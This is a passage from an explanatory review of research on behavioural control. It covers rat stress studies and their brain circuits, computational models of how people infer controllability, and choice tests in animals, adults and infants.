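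In rats, the goal-directed system depends on the prelimbic cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, and on the dorsomedial striatum, a region deeper in the brain. Habits depend on the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum. In *Control over a stressor involves the posterior dorsal striatum* (2014), Amat, Christianson and colleagues blocked NMDA receptors, which help neurons change their connections during learning, in one of these two parts of the striatum. Blocking them in the dorsomedial striatum during escapable shock removed the protection, and the raphe responded as though the rats had no control. Blocking them in the dorsolateral striatum did not affect the protection. Both groups learned to turn the wheel normally.

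Control protects rats only when they learn it with the goal-directed system, which compares the two probabilities in the contingency formula. Rats can escape the shock without this system. It is related to wanting, because it also tracks the value of the outcome. But the outcome here is relief from shock, and the results don't require the rat to value control as well.

The researchers inferred which system the rats were using from the brain regions involved. Costanza-Chavez says only that "in theory" rats must use the habit system when the goal-directed one is unavailable. A direct test would be to change the setup so that the shocks end by themselves, whether or not the rats turn the wheel. Rats that were turning it from habit should continue for longer than rats using the goal-directed system.

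Until recently, almost all of this research used male rats. Females learn to turn the wheel as well as males do, but control does not protect them. Baratta and colleagues trace the difference to the habit system. During escapable shock, females showed more activity in the dorsolateral striatum and males in the dorsomedial striatum. When the researchers inactivated the dorsolateral striatum in females, control protected them too.

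Dopamine, another chemical messenger, seems to explain why the sexes differ. During escapable shock, dopamine in the prelimbic cortex rose only briefly in males but stayed high throughout the session in females, and too much dopamine can impair that region. A drug that blocked one type of dopamine receptor there shifted females towards the goal-directed system, and they then benefited from control.

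| Rats | Could they end the shocks? | Later protection |
|---|---|---|
| Males | Yes | Yes |
| Males | No | No |
| Males with the prefrontal cortex silenced | Yes | No |
| Males with the prefrontal cortex excited | No | Yes |
| Males with the dorsomedial striatum blocked | Yes | No |
| Males with the dorsolateral striatum blocked | Yes | Yes |
| Females | Yes | No |
| Females with the dorsolateral striatum inactivated | Yes | Yes |

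Among the rats with control, counting wheel turns would not have distinguished the protected from the unprotected. All of them wanted the shock to end and knew how to end it, at least in the sense that they reliably did so.

Baratta and colleagues say nobody knows whether people show a similar sex difference. It may be reversed in people, since in the experiment by Meier and colleagues, control limited negative feelings in women but not in men.

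### What control leaves unchanged

Control over shocks leaves many of their effects unchanged, including the rise in stress hormones, the reduced liking for sugar water, many immune responses, and the activity of the nerves that govern heart rate and other automatic functions. If control simply made shocks less unpleasant, it should reduce all of their effects. Control makes learned fears fade faster, but it does not reduce freezing at the smell of a predator.

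Baratta and colleagues attribute this pattern to the brain's connections. Another part of the medial prefrontal cortex inhibits the amygdala, which is central to learned fear. Freezing at a predator's smell, however, does not depend on the amygdala. On their account, control changes only the behaviours that these prefrontal connections can influence.

Control can protect rats without any sign that it makes the experience more pleasant, so "control feels better" is too simple a summary. Researchers often measure whether an animal can still enjoy things by how much it likes sugar water, and rats with control lose as much of that liking as yoked rats do. This does not show that rats are indifferent to control, because a rat might prefer shocks it can end and still find them just as stressful. But the protection is no evidence that rats enjoy being in control.

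### Persistence and the warm spot

Control also affects how hard animals try later, as the immunized dogs' extra pressing suggested. These findings come closer to showing a motive. Coleman, Costanza-Chavez and colleagues (2023), in *Prior experience with behavioral control over stress facilitates social dominance*, found that control over shocks can even help a rat win contests against other rats.

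The researchers cooled the floor of a cage to 0°C and put a heated disc in one corner, at about 35°C and just large enough for one rat. Three unfamiliar rats then competed for it for 20 minutes. A week earlier, one had been able to end its shocks, one had been yoked and one had received no shocks. In 11 contests, the rats that had controlled their shocks spent more time on the disc than either of the other groups, which did not differ from each other. Because the rats were competing for one disc, their scores depended on one another, and the main statistical test did not allow for this. But the researchers found the same advantage when they repeated the experiment as part of a drug study.

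The drug study also showed that the effect depends on the prelimbic cortex. When the researchers silenced that region during the wheel session, the rats still learned to end the shocks but gained no advantage in the contest. They held the warm spot for less time than rats that had received no shocks. Control gave females no advantage, and the advantage in males had disappeared after 30 days.

The rats may have learned to expect effort to succeed, come to want dominance over other rats, or come to find effort less unpleasant. The earlier formula for the incentive to act shows why we can't tell these explanations apart from the rats' wins alone. Suppose warmth has a value of 10 to a rat, the effort of resisting a push has a value of −4, and the rat expects resistance to raise its chance of keeping the spot by 0.3.

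| What changes after control | Incentive to resist a push |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1 |
| The rat expects resistance to work better | 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2 |
| Beating the others is worth an extra 10 | 0.3 × 20 − 4 = 2 |
| Resistance takes less effort | 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 |

The rat gives way in the first case and resists in the other three.

The rats' behaviour on the warm spot favours the explanations based on effort. Rats that had had control resisted more when others pushed them. They did not start more pushes, though an animal that wanted to dominate might be expected to. Recordings from mice also support these explanations. The review *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* describes prefrontal neurons that fire more when a mouse pushes or resists an opponent, but not when it retreats. This suggests that the region supports persistence.

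Costanza-Chavez then tested rats without an opponent. The rats learned to push a hollow cylinder out of a tube, and Costanza-Chavez added weights until each rat failed to push it out within five minutes. A week after the shock session, rats that had been able to control the shock pushed more weight than before, while yoked and unshocked rats did not change. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant, but a wish to dominate can't easily explain it, because the rats had no opponent.

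The result also doesn't explain why the rats pushed the cylinder. They received no food or warmth for it, yet during training, before any shocks, they were already pushing roughly their own body weight. They may have wanted to get past it and explore the cage at the other end, or they may have liked making it move, which would be close to a drive for control. An experimenter could test this by offering a second, empty tube. A rat that only wanted to reach the other cage would take the empty tube, while one that liked moving things would sometimes choose the blocked one.

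A similar choice could test whether a rat wants to dominate. If each rat had its own warm spot, a rat that wanted only warmth would stay on it, but one that wanted to dominate might still push others off theirs. To test for a raised expectation that effort will succeed, the experimenter could make pushing useless, for instance by moving the warm spot on a fixed schedule. Rats that merely had this expectation should try hard at first and then stop.

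Costanza-Chavez also had pairs of rats meet head-on in a tube, where the loser had to back out. Rats that had controlled their shocks won most of their contests against unshocked opponents. They also pushed more than yoked rats did, unlike in the warm-spot contest, although a rat can do little else to win in a narrow tube. Other rats controlled their shocks while a drug quieted the connections from the thalamus to the prelimbic cortex, which are part of the goal-directed system. These rats lost more often than they won. Control therefore helped a rat compete later only if this system was working when the rat learned to use the wheel. That fits a learned expectation that effort works, though a desire to win could depend on the same system.

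Winning can in turn protect rats from the effects of shock. Coleman and colleagues gave inescapable shocks to males that had come first in at least four of five warm-spot contests. Serotonin in the raphe soon returned to normal, and in a separate test similar winners remained as sociable as unshocked rats. Rats that spent as much time on the warm spot without competing gained no protection, so warmth did not explain the effect. But, as with the "executive" monkeys, the roles were not assigned at random, so the winners may have been hardier to begin with.

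### Recent evidence and the predictability objection

Recent evidence mostly supports the circuit but is limited. Costanza-Chavez recorded activity in the connections from the thalamus to the prelimbic cortex. During the first ten shocks, this activity rose in six rats with control and fell in two yoked rats. By the last ten, the difference seemed to have disappeared. Two yoked rats are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is consistent with the connections being most active while a rat is discovering that its action works.

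Reviews still accept the circuit. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, published in 2026, uses the 2005 silencing experiment to explain how the brain distinguishes controllable from uncontrollable stress. In *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025) suggest that learning to perceive control could protect people against depression. They still describe helplessness as learned, a view Maier and Seligman now reject. Neither review adds a new test of the circuit, and most of the supporting experiments come from the same laboratory in Boulder. Independent replications of the silencing and activation experiments would strengthen the case.

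An older objection is that rats become helpless because the shocks are unpredictable, not because they lack control. Conoscenti and Fanselow cite experiments in which a signal before each shock prevented later failures to escape, even though the rats could not control the shocks. They also report that rats fail to escape only if the shock box and the test box smell alike, usually because of urine and faeces from shocked animals. Cleaning one of the boxes eliminates the failures. Helplessness in the shuttle box may therefore carry over to new places less easily than people often suppose.

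The psychologist Thomas Minor offers a different explanation, in which fear uses up a rat's energy and passivity saves what is left. A warning might help by letting the rat relax between shocks. In support of this theory, rats that consume glucose after the shocks do not become helpless. But the theory does not explain why rats with damage to the amygdala, which show no fear, still fail to escape after inescapable shock.

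If a warning can prevent helplessness, lack of control is not enough to cause it. This is a bigger problem for the 1976 theory than for the revised one, in which passivity comes from prolonged activity in the raphe. A warning might reduce that activity without involving the circuit that detects control.

Predictability complicates the yoked comparison, because a rat with a working wheel can tell when a shock is about to end and its yoked partner cannot. An experimenter could give yoked rats a signal just before each shock ends. If they then did as well as their partners, the apparent benefit of control might come from predicting relief. The experiments would then show even less about a desire for control, because an animal can know when a shock will stop without wanting to be the one who stops it.

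## Models of how people infer whether they have control

The rat experiments suggest where the brain detects control, but not what calculation it uses. Researchers who study people have written possible calculations as equations and checked how well each one matches people's choices. In these models the controllability estimate is a number, so we can see what raises or lowers it and what it affects.

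### Helplessness as a prior belief

*A Bayesian Formulation of Behavioral Control* (2009), by Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan, treats helplessness as a prior belief about control, meaning a belief held before seeing any evidence in a new situation. Bayes' rule is the formula for combining that belief with evidence. *Psychiatry*, a paper by Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan, tests a simpler version, in which an action gives more control the more reliably it produces the same result.

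Suppose someone has pulled the lever of a slot machine N times. In this model, they predict the next payout by mixing what they have seen with a guess that every payout is equally likely:

P(payout) = (α × equal guess + number of times it came up) / (α + N)

Someone with an α near zero expects the machine to keep paying out as it has, which the researchers treat as expecting a lot of control. With a large α, a person expects past payouts to be of little use in predicting the next one.

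In their example, a machine that can pay from 1 to 5 has paid 2 twice and 4 three times. Beside it is a new machine that nobody has tried. If the player has two pulls left, the formula gives these expected totals:

| Prior belief | Known machine first | New machine first |
|---|---|---|
| High control (α near 0) | 6.40 | 6.72 |
| Low control (α = 5) | 6.21 | 6.16 |

The player who expects control should try the new machine, because if it pays 5 it will probably pay 5 again, and if it pays badly the player can go back. The player who expects little control should stay with the known machine, because one good payout would be little help in predicting the next. Both players want the money equally, and neither gets anything extra from being in control.

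The researchers tested 17 healthy people and 15 with major depression in an imaginary casino with 100 rooms and eight choices in each. The machines were erratic in the first 50 rooms and fairly reliable in the rest, a little like moving from inescapable to escapable shocks. People who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire chose as though they expected less control, mainly in the second half. Those who reported less enjoyment of life chose as though rewards mattered less to them, which the model represents with a separate number. The sample was small and the researchers paid only the healthy participants, but the experiment shows how a model can separate expecting no control from not caring about the outcome.

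### One belief updated by hand

A model by Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, is simple enough to work through on paper. It compares two hypotheses. If there is control, each action has its own chance of bringing a reward. If there is no control, the chance is the same whatever the person does. After each outcome, the odds change like this:

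new odds of control = old odds × P(outcome if control) / P(outcome if no control)

Both probabilities come from experience. A simple estimate of the chance of a reward is (rewards + 1) / (trials + 2), which is one half before the first trial. Under the control hypothesis, the counts include only trials with the same action, while under the no-control hypothesis they include all trials.

Suppose a person starts out undecided and alternates between pressing a button and waiting, and a reward arrives every time.

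| Trial | Action | P(reward) if control | P(reward) if no control | Belief in control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Press | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 2 | Wait | 1/2 | 2/3 | 43% |
| 3 | Press | 2/3 | 3/4 | 40% |
| 4 | Wait | 2/3 | 4/5 | 36% |

The first reward favours neither hypothesis, because it was equally likely under both. On the second trial the person waits for the first time. If the person has control, the earlier reward for pressing is not evidence about waiting, so the chance of a reward is still one half. If the person has no control, the earlier reward raises that chance to two thirds. A reward on the second trial therefore favours the no-control hypothesis.

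If waiting had brought nothing on trials 2 and 4, the person's belief in control would have risen to 77%. If the person had pressed on all four trials, it would have stayed at 50%, because both hypotheses would have given the same probabilities on every trial. An animal that always presses cannot learn whether it has control for the same reason.

A low prior can also outweigh good evidence. Someone who starts out 20% confident that they have control, and then finds that pressing works twice and waiting fails twice, ends at 45%. They saw the same evidence as the person who reached 77%, but they still think control is less likely than not. Shocked rats that struggle to learn that crossing a box stops the shock could be in a similar position. The calculation does not include any desire for control.

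### Reflexive and learned action

Dorfman and Gershman use this belief to explain why people sometimes act on reflex. Animals tend to approach things that have gone with reward, even when approaching doesn't help. Psychologists call this reflexive tendency Pavlovian, and call learning which action pays off instrumental. If c is the belief in control, the value of an action in the model is:

value = c × learned value + (1 − c) × reflexive value

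After the four trials in the table, c is 0.36. Pressing and waiting have the same learned value, 0.75, because both always worked. The reflexive value is 0.83 for pressing and zero for waiting. The totals are 0.80 for pressing and 0.27 for waiting, so the person will usually press even though it makes no difference. Here a low estimate of control produces more action. Dorfman and Gershman expect it to produce less action with punishments, where the reflex is to hold back, but they did not test punishments.

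They ran two online experiments, with 185 and 129 participants after excluding those who often responded wrongly. Participants learned whether to press the space bar when they saw each of several coloured squares. One square gave a reward 75% of the time if they pressed, and another gave a reward 75% of the time if they didn't. An additional square varied how controllable the task was, with pressing rewarded 80% of the time in the high-control condition and 50% in the low-control condition.

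In both experiments, people in the low-control condition did better on the square that required pressing, relative to the one that required waiting, than people in the high-control condition, as a stronger reflex would produce. The effects were small (0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations). A model in which the balance changed with experience also fitted the choices better than one in which it was fixed for each person. The high-control condition also offered more rewards, but if these had encouraged pressing, the difference should have gone the other way.

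### Actors and spectators

Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, removed rewards from their main task. Participants saw a shape, picked one of two colours, and then saw another shape. Depending on a hidden rule that changed without warning, the next shape was determined either by the colour they picked or only by the previous shape. After every six or seven trials, the researchers asked which shape would come next if the participant picked, say, blue, and which if they picked yellow. Different answers suggested that the participant thought the choice affected the next shape.

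In the model, a person learns two sets of predictions. The "actor" predictions use the current shape and the chosen colour, while the "spectator" predictions use only the shape. A running score tracks how much better the actor predictions do:

new score = old score + learning rate × (actor probability − spectator probability − old score)

Suppose the actor predictions assigned a probability of 0.8 to the shape that appeared, and the spectator predictions assigned it 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.14. The model converts this score into a controllability estimate between 0 and 1, using a threshold for how much evidence a person needs. The estimate sets how far the person relies on the actor predictions. For example, to predict where a car will go, a person needs to consider their own steering if they are driving, but should watch the driver's steering if they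 are a passenger.

The researchers ran the task with 50 people, then with 32 in a brain scanner. In the first group, the model correctly predicted 72.1% of the time whether a person's two answers would differ, compared with 66.5% for a model with only actor predictions. In the scanner, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and striatum varied with the difference between the two sets of predictions. These are broadly the regions implicated in the rat experiments, although a scan can't show that the calculation depends on them.

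In a third experiment, 54 people first received mild electric shocks. Half could learn which of six keys prevented each shock, and the other half were yoked to them. In the later task, which had no shocks, the fitted threshold was about one standard deviation higher in the yoked group, meaning they needed more evidence before treating a rule as controllable. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or speed, so there was no sign that the yoked group cared less about the task.

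Ligneul and colleagues conclude that uncontrollable shocks lowered people's estimates of how much control they had. But they had no group without shocks, so the experience of control may instead have raised the estimates of the half who could control the shocks, as Maier and Seligman's revised theory would suggest.

### Prediction, causation and regularity

Researchers disagree about what a controllability estimate should measure. Many earlier experiments treated control as how well actions predict outcomes. Ligneul and colleagues object that a weather forecaster's statements predict rain without causing it. They prefer transfer entropy, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state when the current state is already known.

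Suppose there are only two shapes, and a person's choice of colour decides which comes next. If the person picks colours at random, an observer who knows only the current shape has one bit of uncertainty about the next, as with a coin toss. An observer who also knows the colour has none, so the transfer entropy is one bit. If the shapes alternate regardless of colour, both observers can predict the next shape perfectly and the transfer entropy is zero. It is also zero if the person always picks blue, even when the colours give control, so an agent has to vary its actions for the measure to detect control.

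If we already know the state of the atmosphere, the forecast doesn't improve our prediction of rain, and the transfer entropy is zero. But if the forecaster has seen a pressure reading that we haven't, the forecast does improve our prediction, and the measure would wrongly indicate that the forecaster has some control over the rain. Choosing actions at random avoids this problem, because nothing can then influence both the action and the outcome.

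Another disagreement is over whether control must make outcomes more regular. Xu and Triesch (2026), in *Infants and Mobiles*, simulated the behaviour of babies who kick more when kicking moves a mobile above them. If a mobile hangs still until the baby kicks and then swings left or right at random, the kick has an effect but makes the mobile less predictable, so a measure based on reduced uncertainty can miss it. Xu and Triesch instead compare the range of outcomes after an action with the range overall, so that any difference counts. In their simulations, this method identified the limb that moved the mobile in cases where a measure based on reduced uncertainty failed. Transfer entropy would also detect the baby's influence, because knowing whether the baby kicked helps to predict whether the mobile will move.

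The measure that Huys and colleagues used has the opposite weakness, as they point out. It gives a high value for control when every action reliably leads to the same result, even though the choice of action then makes no difference. They also note that an agent able to bring about every outcome except the one it cares about has little control in the everyday sense.

*The resource elasticity of control* (Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar, 2026) defines control as the share of reward that a person's actions can secure. By this definition, a rat that could switch a light on and off but not stop a shock would have no control, whereas it would have some if control were measured by transfer entropy. The reward-based definition helps explain when people make an effort. But it cannot account for wanting control that brings no reward, because it does not count that as control.

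### Working out who is in control

In everyday life, other people's actions can also explain an outcome. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting*, with 103 participants, 30 of them in a brain scanner. Participants met in pairs, heard the instructions together and went to separate rooms, where each unknowingly played with a computer program instead of the other person. On each trial, both players chose between two options, and the participant saw the other player's choice and whether they had both won or lost. Only one player was in control at a time, and control switched every 20 to 30 trials without warning. Both players won 80% of the time when the one in control chose the better option, and 20% of the time when that player chose the other.

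During half of the trials, the researchers asked participants every two or three trials who had caused the outcome. Participants were right 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more likely to name themselves when their own choices had matched the outcomes, and less likely when their partner's had.

The model compares how likely the outcome would be with the participant in control and with the partner in control. Suppose the participant picks an option with an 80% chance of winning, the partner picks one with a 40% chance, and they win. If the participant began with a 50% belief that they were in control, that belief rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. If the partner's option also had an 80% chance, the belief would stay at 50%. Repeated success therefore gives participants no reason to think they are in control when their partner's options were equally likely to win.

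Wins and losses also biased the estimate. When the other evidence was evenly balanced, the fitted bias turned a belief of 50% into about 56% after a win and 44% after a loss. People with a stronger bias after wins more often had an illusion of control, claiming to be in control when their partner was. But they also chose better late in the periods when they were in control. Kim and colleagues suggest that the bias helps people notice when control has returned to them.

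The bias doesn't show that people want control. Someone who simply wanted to feel in control would have reason to claim the losses too, but participants tended to blame their partner for those, which looks more like taking credit for good results. Kim and colleagues also call the bias innate, but their participants were university students with an average age of 24, who could have learned it.

A general belief in one's own control doesn't always lead to overconfidence. Mancinelli, Roiser and Dayan (2021), in *Internality and the internalisation of failure*, asked 35 people to steer unreliable vehicles to goals within 14 seconds. The more rewarding goals were usually further away. People who said that what happened in their lives depended on themselves learned faster from failure that the distant goals were out of reach, and chose them less often. People who attribute a failure to themselves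 rather than to bad luck have more reason to change their plans, because the failure is evidence of what they can achieve.

Having control can also make people slower to change their minds. In *Controllability boosts neural and cognitive signatures of changes-of-mind in uncertain environments*, Rouault, Weiss and colleagues (2022) gave 33 people matched evidence that either came from a source they had chosen or appeared without their choosing. Participants switched their answer on 22% of trials when they had chosen the source and 32% when they had not. With control, they needed more contrary evidence before switching and were slightly more accurate.

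### How the estimate affects choice

In Kim and colleagues' model, the estimate determines how closely people's choices follow the values they have learned. A number called β represents this. At zero, a person chooses at random, and the higher it is, the more consistently they pick the better option. It changes with the odds of being in control:

β = baseline × (belief in own control / belief in partner's control)^τ

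A positive τ means that people rely more on what they have learned when they think they are in control. The average fitted τ was about 0.74. In an illustrative case, the baseline is 3 and two options have learned values of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Belief in own control | Value of better option | Value of worse option | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 61% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 77% |
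| 80% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 97% |

The values are the same in every row. Believing in control makes the person use these values more, but doesn't make winning worth more. Consistent with this, participants chose the better option more often just after saying they had caused the outcome.

The other fitted models also leave the estimate of control out of the reward. Dorfman and Gershman's model uses it to balance reflexive values against learned ones, and Ligneul and colleagues' model uses it to balance two sets of predictions. An agent built on any of these models would adjust to having or losing control, but it would not give up any winnings to have control for its own sake.

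Some models work differently. Kim and colleagues mention a study by Wang and colleagues in which control raised the value itself, although this could be because people expect control to bring better results later. Xu and Triesch's simulated babies act more with whichever limb seems to have the most influence, even though they get no reward for moving the mobile. Their estimate of influence drives what they do, as in artificial agents built to seek empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can affect what they later observe. Other simulations produce the same increase in kicking by treating the mobile's movement as an ordinary reward, so the increase alone doesn't show which description fits real babies.

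### What a model without a control bonus can miss

These models show that an estimate of control can shape behaviour without a drive for control. Because they include no bonus for control, they can't be used to test whether people have such a drive.

In Kim and colleagues' task, adding such a bonus would hardly change the predictions. Whether a participant was in control didn't depend on which option they picked, so the bonus K from the earlier formula would add the same amount to both. If the options are worth 0.7 and 0.3, adding 0.2 to each makes them 0.9 and 0.5, and the difference is still 0.4. The choices would therefore look the same whether or not the participant liked being in control.

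Solomyak and colleagues' experiment gave people more opportunity to show a liking for control. Its 514 online participants searched imaginary planets for treasure worth 150 coins. They could walk for free, which led to the treasure 20% of the time, or buy tickets for a vehicle to a destination of their choice. One ticket cost 40 coins, two cost 60 and three cost 80. Extra tickets improved the chance of boarding on some planets but not others, so participants had to work out whether control was available and whether spending more would increase it. A single ticket was worth buying only if it gave more than a one-in-three chance of boarding.

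On planets where boarding usually failed, participants still bought tickets on about 47% of trips, although walking was the better choice. In Solomyak and colleagues' model, this comes partly from what people believed about control before they arrived, and partly from a general preference for buying one, two or three tickets. That preference could include a liking for control, for the boarding game, or for doing something instead of nothing. The researchers did not try to separate these, because they assumed that people are unlikely to spend resources on control that brings no extra reward. However, participants in Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' study did roughly that when they paid to choose a shape.

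No study seems to have fitted a model with both a controllability estimate and a bonus for control to people's choices. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* comes closest. It compared models with and without a bonus for rewards that people had obtained by choosing freely. In the first experiment, 41 of 58 participants preferred to choose for themselves, and the best model for 33 of those 41 included the bonus. But none of these models included a changing estimate of control. A later experiment weakened people's control over which picture their key press selected, but the paper analysed the results with standard regressions instead of a model containing both terms.

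Researchers could vary the prize to tell a bonus from a mistaken estimate. Suppose someone can pick for themselves or let a device pick, and both are right half the time. If the person wrongly believes they are right 65% of the time, choosing for themselves seems worth an extra £1.50 when the prize is £10 and an extra £15 when it is £100. If they know the true odds but enjoy choosing, the extra amount might be £1.50 both times. Enjoyment could also grow with the prize, so the researchers would also need to ask people how often they expected to be right.

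## Choice tests with nothing else to gain

A choice test lets subjects decide whether to have control, whereas most of the experiments so far gave it to them or withheld it. The subject picks between an option that leads to a further choice and one that does not, and the experimenter makes the expected reward the same for both. A subject that keeps picking the option with the further choice must be getting something from it besides the reward.

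That something could be control, but there are other possible explanations. Having a choice usually leads to better outcomes outside the laboratory, so people and animals could learn to like it. Choosing can also reveal how good the options are, and people may expect to choose better than a computer would. An experimenter has to rule out each explanation separately.

### Pigeons, hens and monkeys

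Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, gave pigeons two white keys to peck. One led to a pair of lit keys, either of which would deliver food, and the other led to a single lit key. The pigeons pecked more at the white key that led to the pair. Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to Choose*, found the same preference in hens, which got three seconds of food after a 20-second interval whether they had one key or two.

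But two lit keys may also give a bird more information than one, and Catania's pigeons preferred informative lights to uninformative ones. Catania and Sagvolden (1980) therefore lit four keys in both the free-choice and forced-choice displays in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*. Pecking a green key produced food after a fixed interval, and pecking a red key produced nothing. The free-choice display had three green keys and one red, while the forced-choice display had one green and three red.

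Both displays had the same number of keys, the same two colours and the same amount of information. Checking the colour of one key at random would give a pigeon 0.81 bits in either display, because each had three keys of one colour and one of the other. The pigeons still consistently preferred free choice, whether the odd-coloured key moved around or stayed in one place. Cerutti and Catania (1997), in *Pigeons' preference for free choice*, later varied key size and found that pigeons were not simply choosing the larger area to peck.

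The choice may still have been useful to the pigeons. Suppose that at any moment a pigeon finds one of the four positions easiest to peck, and that the odd-coloured key moves at random. The easiest key is then green 75% of the time in the free-choice display and 25% of the time in the forced-choice display. With free choice, the pigeon gets the same food but can get it from the easiest key more often. Catania and Sagvolden suggest that pigeons could learn to prefer free choice because it more often includes the option they want at that moment. Or they could have inherited the preference because it helped their ancestors survive.

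Having a choice is also not quite the same as having control. A pigeon with one green key controls the food as fully as a pigeon with three, because either one gets food if it pecks green and none if it doesn't. The extra keys only add more ways to get the food. The experiment therefore tests whether pigeons like having options, which is only part of what people mean by wanting control.

Monkeys also seem to like having options. The review *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (2023) describes an experiment by Perdue and colleagues in which monkeys picked one of two icons. One let them choose the order of their tasks, and the other let a computer choose it. The monkeys preferred to choose, even when the computer copied orders they had chosen before. Because the orders were copied, the monkeys were probably not avoiding bad ones. But a monkey may not want the same order every time, so choosing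 could still have gotten it an order it liked better.

In another experiment that the review describes, Perdue and Brown gave capuchin monkeys two icons that differed in risk but gave the same average reward. Whichever icon a monkey didn't pick shrank and eventually disappeared. The monkeys periodically picked the icon they liked less, which kept it available. This could be a sign of a drive for control, but keeping both options also makes sense for an animal whose preferences might change.

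### The striatum and a coming choice

In *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, Leotti and Delgado (2011) showed participants a cue before each trial. The cue indicated whether they would choose between two options or have to accept the computer's selection. Both options paid equally well, so choosing brought no advantage. Participants still said they liked the choice cues more, and while they waited to choose, these cues produced more activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward and motivation. Ly and colleagues report a similar result from a task in which people could only lose money.

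The activity suggests that people were anticipating something, but it can't show what. If they thought they would win more often by choosing, they would have expected a larger reward when they saw the cue. Kool and colleagues (2013) describe this mistake, known as the illusion of control. In a classic study by Ellen Langer, people who had picked their own lottery ticket were less willing to trade it than people who had been given one, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

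Leotti and Delgado's task also made it hard to separate the response to a coming choice from the response to the reward that followed. Romaniuk, Sandu and colleagues (2019), in *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning*, added a delay of 1.5 to 4 seconds between the selection and its result. They tested 122 people with no history of major mental illness, and the choice cue again produced more activity in the striatum. 93% of participants said they preferred the trials with a choice.

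That figure is impressive, but the participants had a practical reason for their answer. Romaniuk and colleagues had changed the task so that one card won 80% of the time and the other 20%. To keep things fair, when participants had no choice, the computer copied what they had chosen three trials earlier. Even so, the median participant won only 62% as many points without a choice as with one. The researchers allowed for this difference when they analysed the brain scans, but it may explain much of the stated preference.

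People with more symptoms of depression showed a weaker striatal response to the choice cue. They may have cared less about choosing, or they may have expected their choices to make less difference. Romaniuk and colleagues didn't measure how much control people expected to have on each trial, so their results fit either explanation.

### Giving up rewards for a choice

The experiments in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* rule out more of the alternatives. On each trial, participants picked either a "free" option, which let them choose between two pictures, or a "forced" option, where the computer told them which picture to select. Each picture had a fixed chance of bringing a reward, shown as a large euro sign. Participants learned these chances in a training phase before they could pick between the free and forced options.

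In the first experiment, with 58 people, the better of the two pictures in the free option won exactly as often as the picture in the forced option. People picked the free option on 65% of trials when both of these pictures won half the time, 62% when both won three quarters of the time and 66% when both always won. In the last case, the other free picture never won, so choosing could only introduce mistakes. People in that case won 98.9% of the time after choosing freely and 100% of the time after being told what to select.

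A second experiment, with 36 people, made the forced option better.

| Forced picture pays | Better free picture pays | People picked the free option |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 68% |
| 85% | 75% | 49% |
| 95% | 75% | 39% |

The researchers estimated that people would be indifferent when the forced picture paid 88% of the time, about 17% more often than the better free one. In the last row, someone who followed the average pattern would win about 87 of 100 trials instead of 95.

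That 17% was not a loss of real money, though, because the euro amounts in the task did not determine what participants were paid. Everyone received €40, although the researchers had said that €10 of it depended on performing every trial correctly. With real money at stake, people might give up less. The experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues is stronger on this point because its participants lost actual earnings by refusing to delegate.

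The 2023 experiments are better at excluding other reasons for choosing:

| Other reason to pick the free option | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| To find out what the pictures pay | People learned this in training, and their preference did not fade during the test |
| Expecting to win more often | People's estimates of the chances were fairly accurate, with no significant difference in accuracy between free and forced pictures |
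| Wanting variety | People still picked the free option 69% of the time when the forced option showed one of two pictures at random |
| Coming to like a picture more after a close decision | The preference remained when one picture always paid and the other never did |

The estimates of the chances come only from the second experiment, so they can't rule out an illusion of control in the others. The results in the table also don't rule out a liking for choice that people learned before they took part. Someone who has spent years getting better meals by reading the menu may want to see one even in a restaurant that serves a single dish. Researchers could test for this by making choosing worse than not choosing for several weeks, then making the two equal again. The liking should weaken if it was learned and be harder to remove if it is innate.

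Some people preferred not to choose, especially when they could make a costly mistake. The researchers explain this with a model in which people weigh the best and worst results of choosing. In simplified form:

value of choosing = w × best result + (1 − w) × worst result + bonus

Here w is the weight on the best result, and the bonus is the extra value of winning through one's own choice. Suppose w is 0.8 and the bonus is 0.1.

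| Better free picture pays | Worse free picture pays | Value of choosing | Value of the forced option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

This person likes choosing in every row but avoids it in the last one because they might pick the wrong picture. A model of this kind fitted 16 of the 58 people best, and for 14 of them the model also had to include the bonus. They became less keen on choosing as the gap between the pictures grew, even though they rarely picked the worse one. So a person with a drive for control can still turn down a choice if their fear of a mistake outweighs that drive.

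In all these tests, the alternative to choosing was letting a computer choose, so they provide little evidence about resistance to control by other people. Researchers study that resistance in games where another person would decide.

### Babies and mobiles

A preference for control would be better evidence of an innate preference in babies than in adults, because adults have had decades to learn that choosing is useful, while babies have had only weeks or months. In the 1970s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the cot. Babies as young as two or three months kicked more when their kicks moved the mobile.

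Yiu, Allen and colleagues review these experiments in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) and argue that ordinary rewards can't explain them. In some studies, babies kept kicking or turning their heads after they had stopped watching the mobile, apart from a quick glance to check that it had moved. Rovee-Collier wrote in 1979 that the babies' control "seems to have become the reward, rather than the specific consequences per se".

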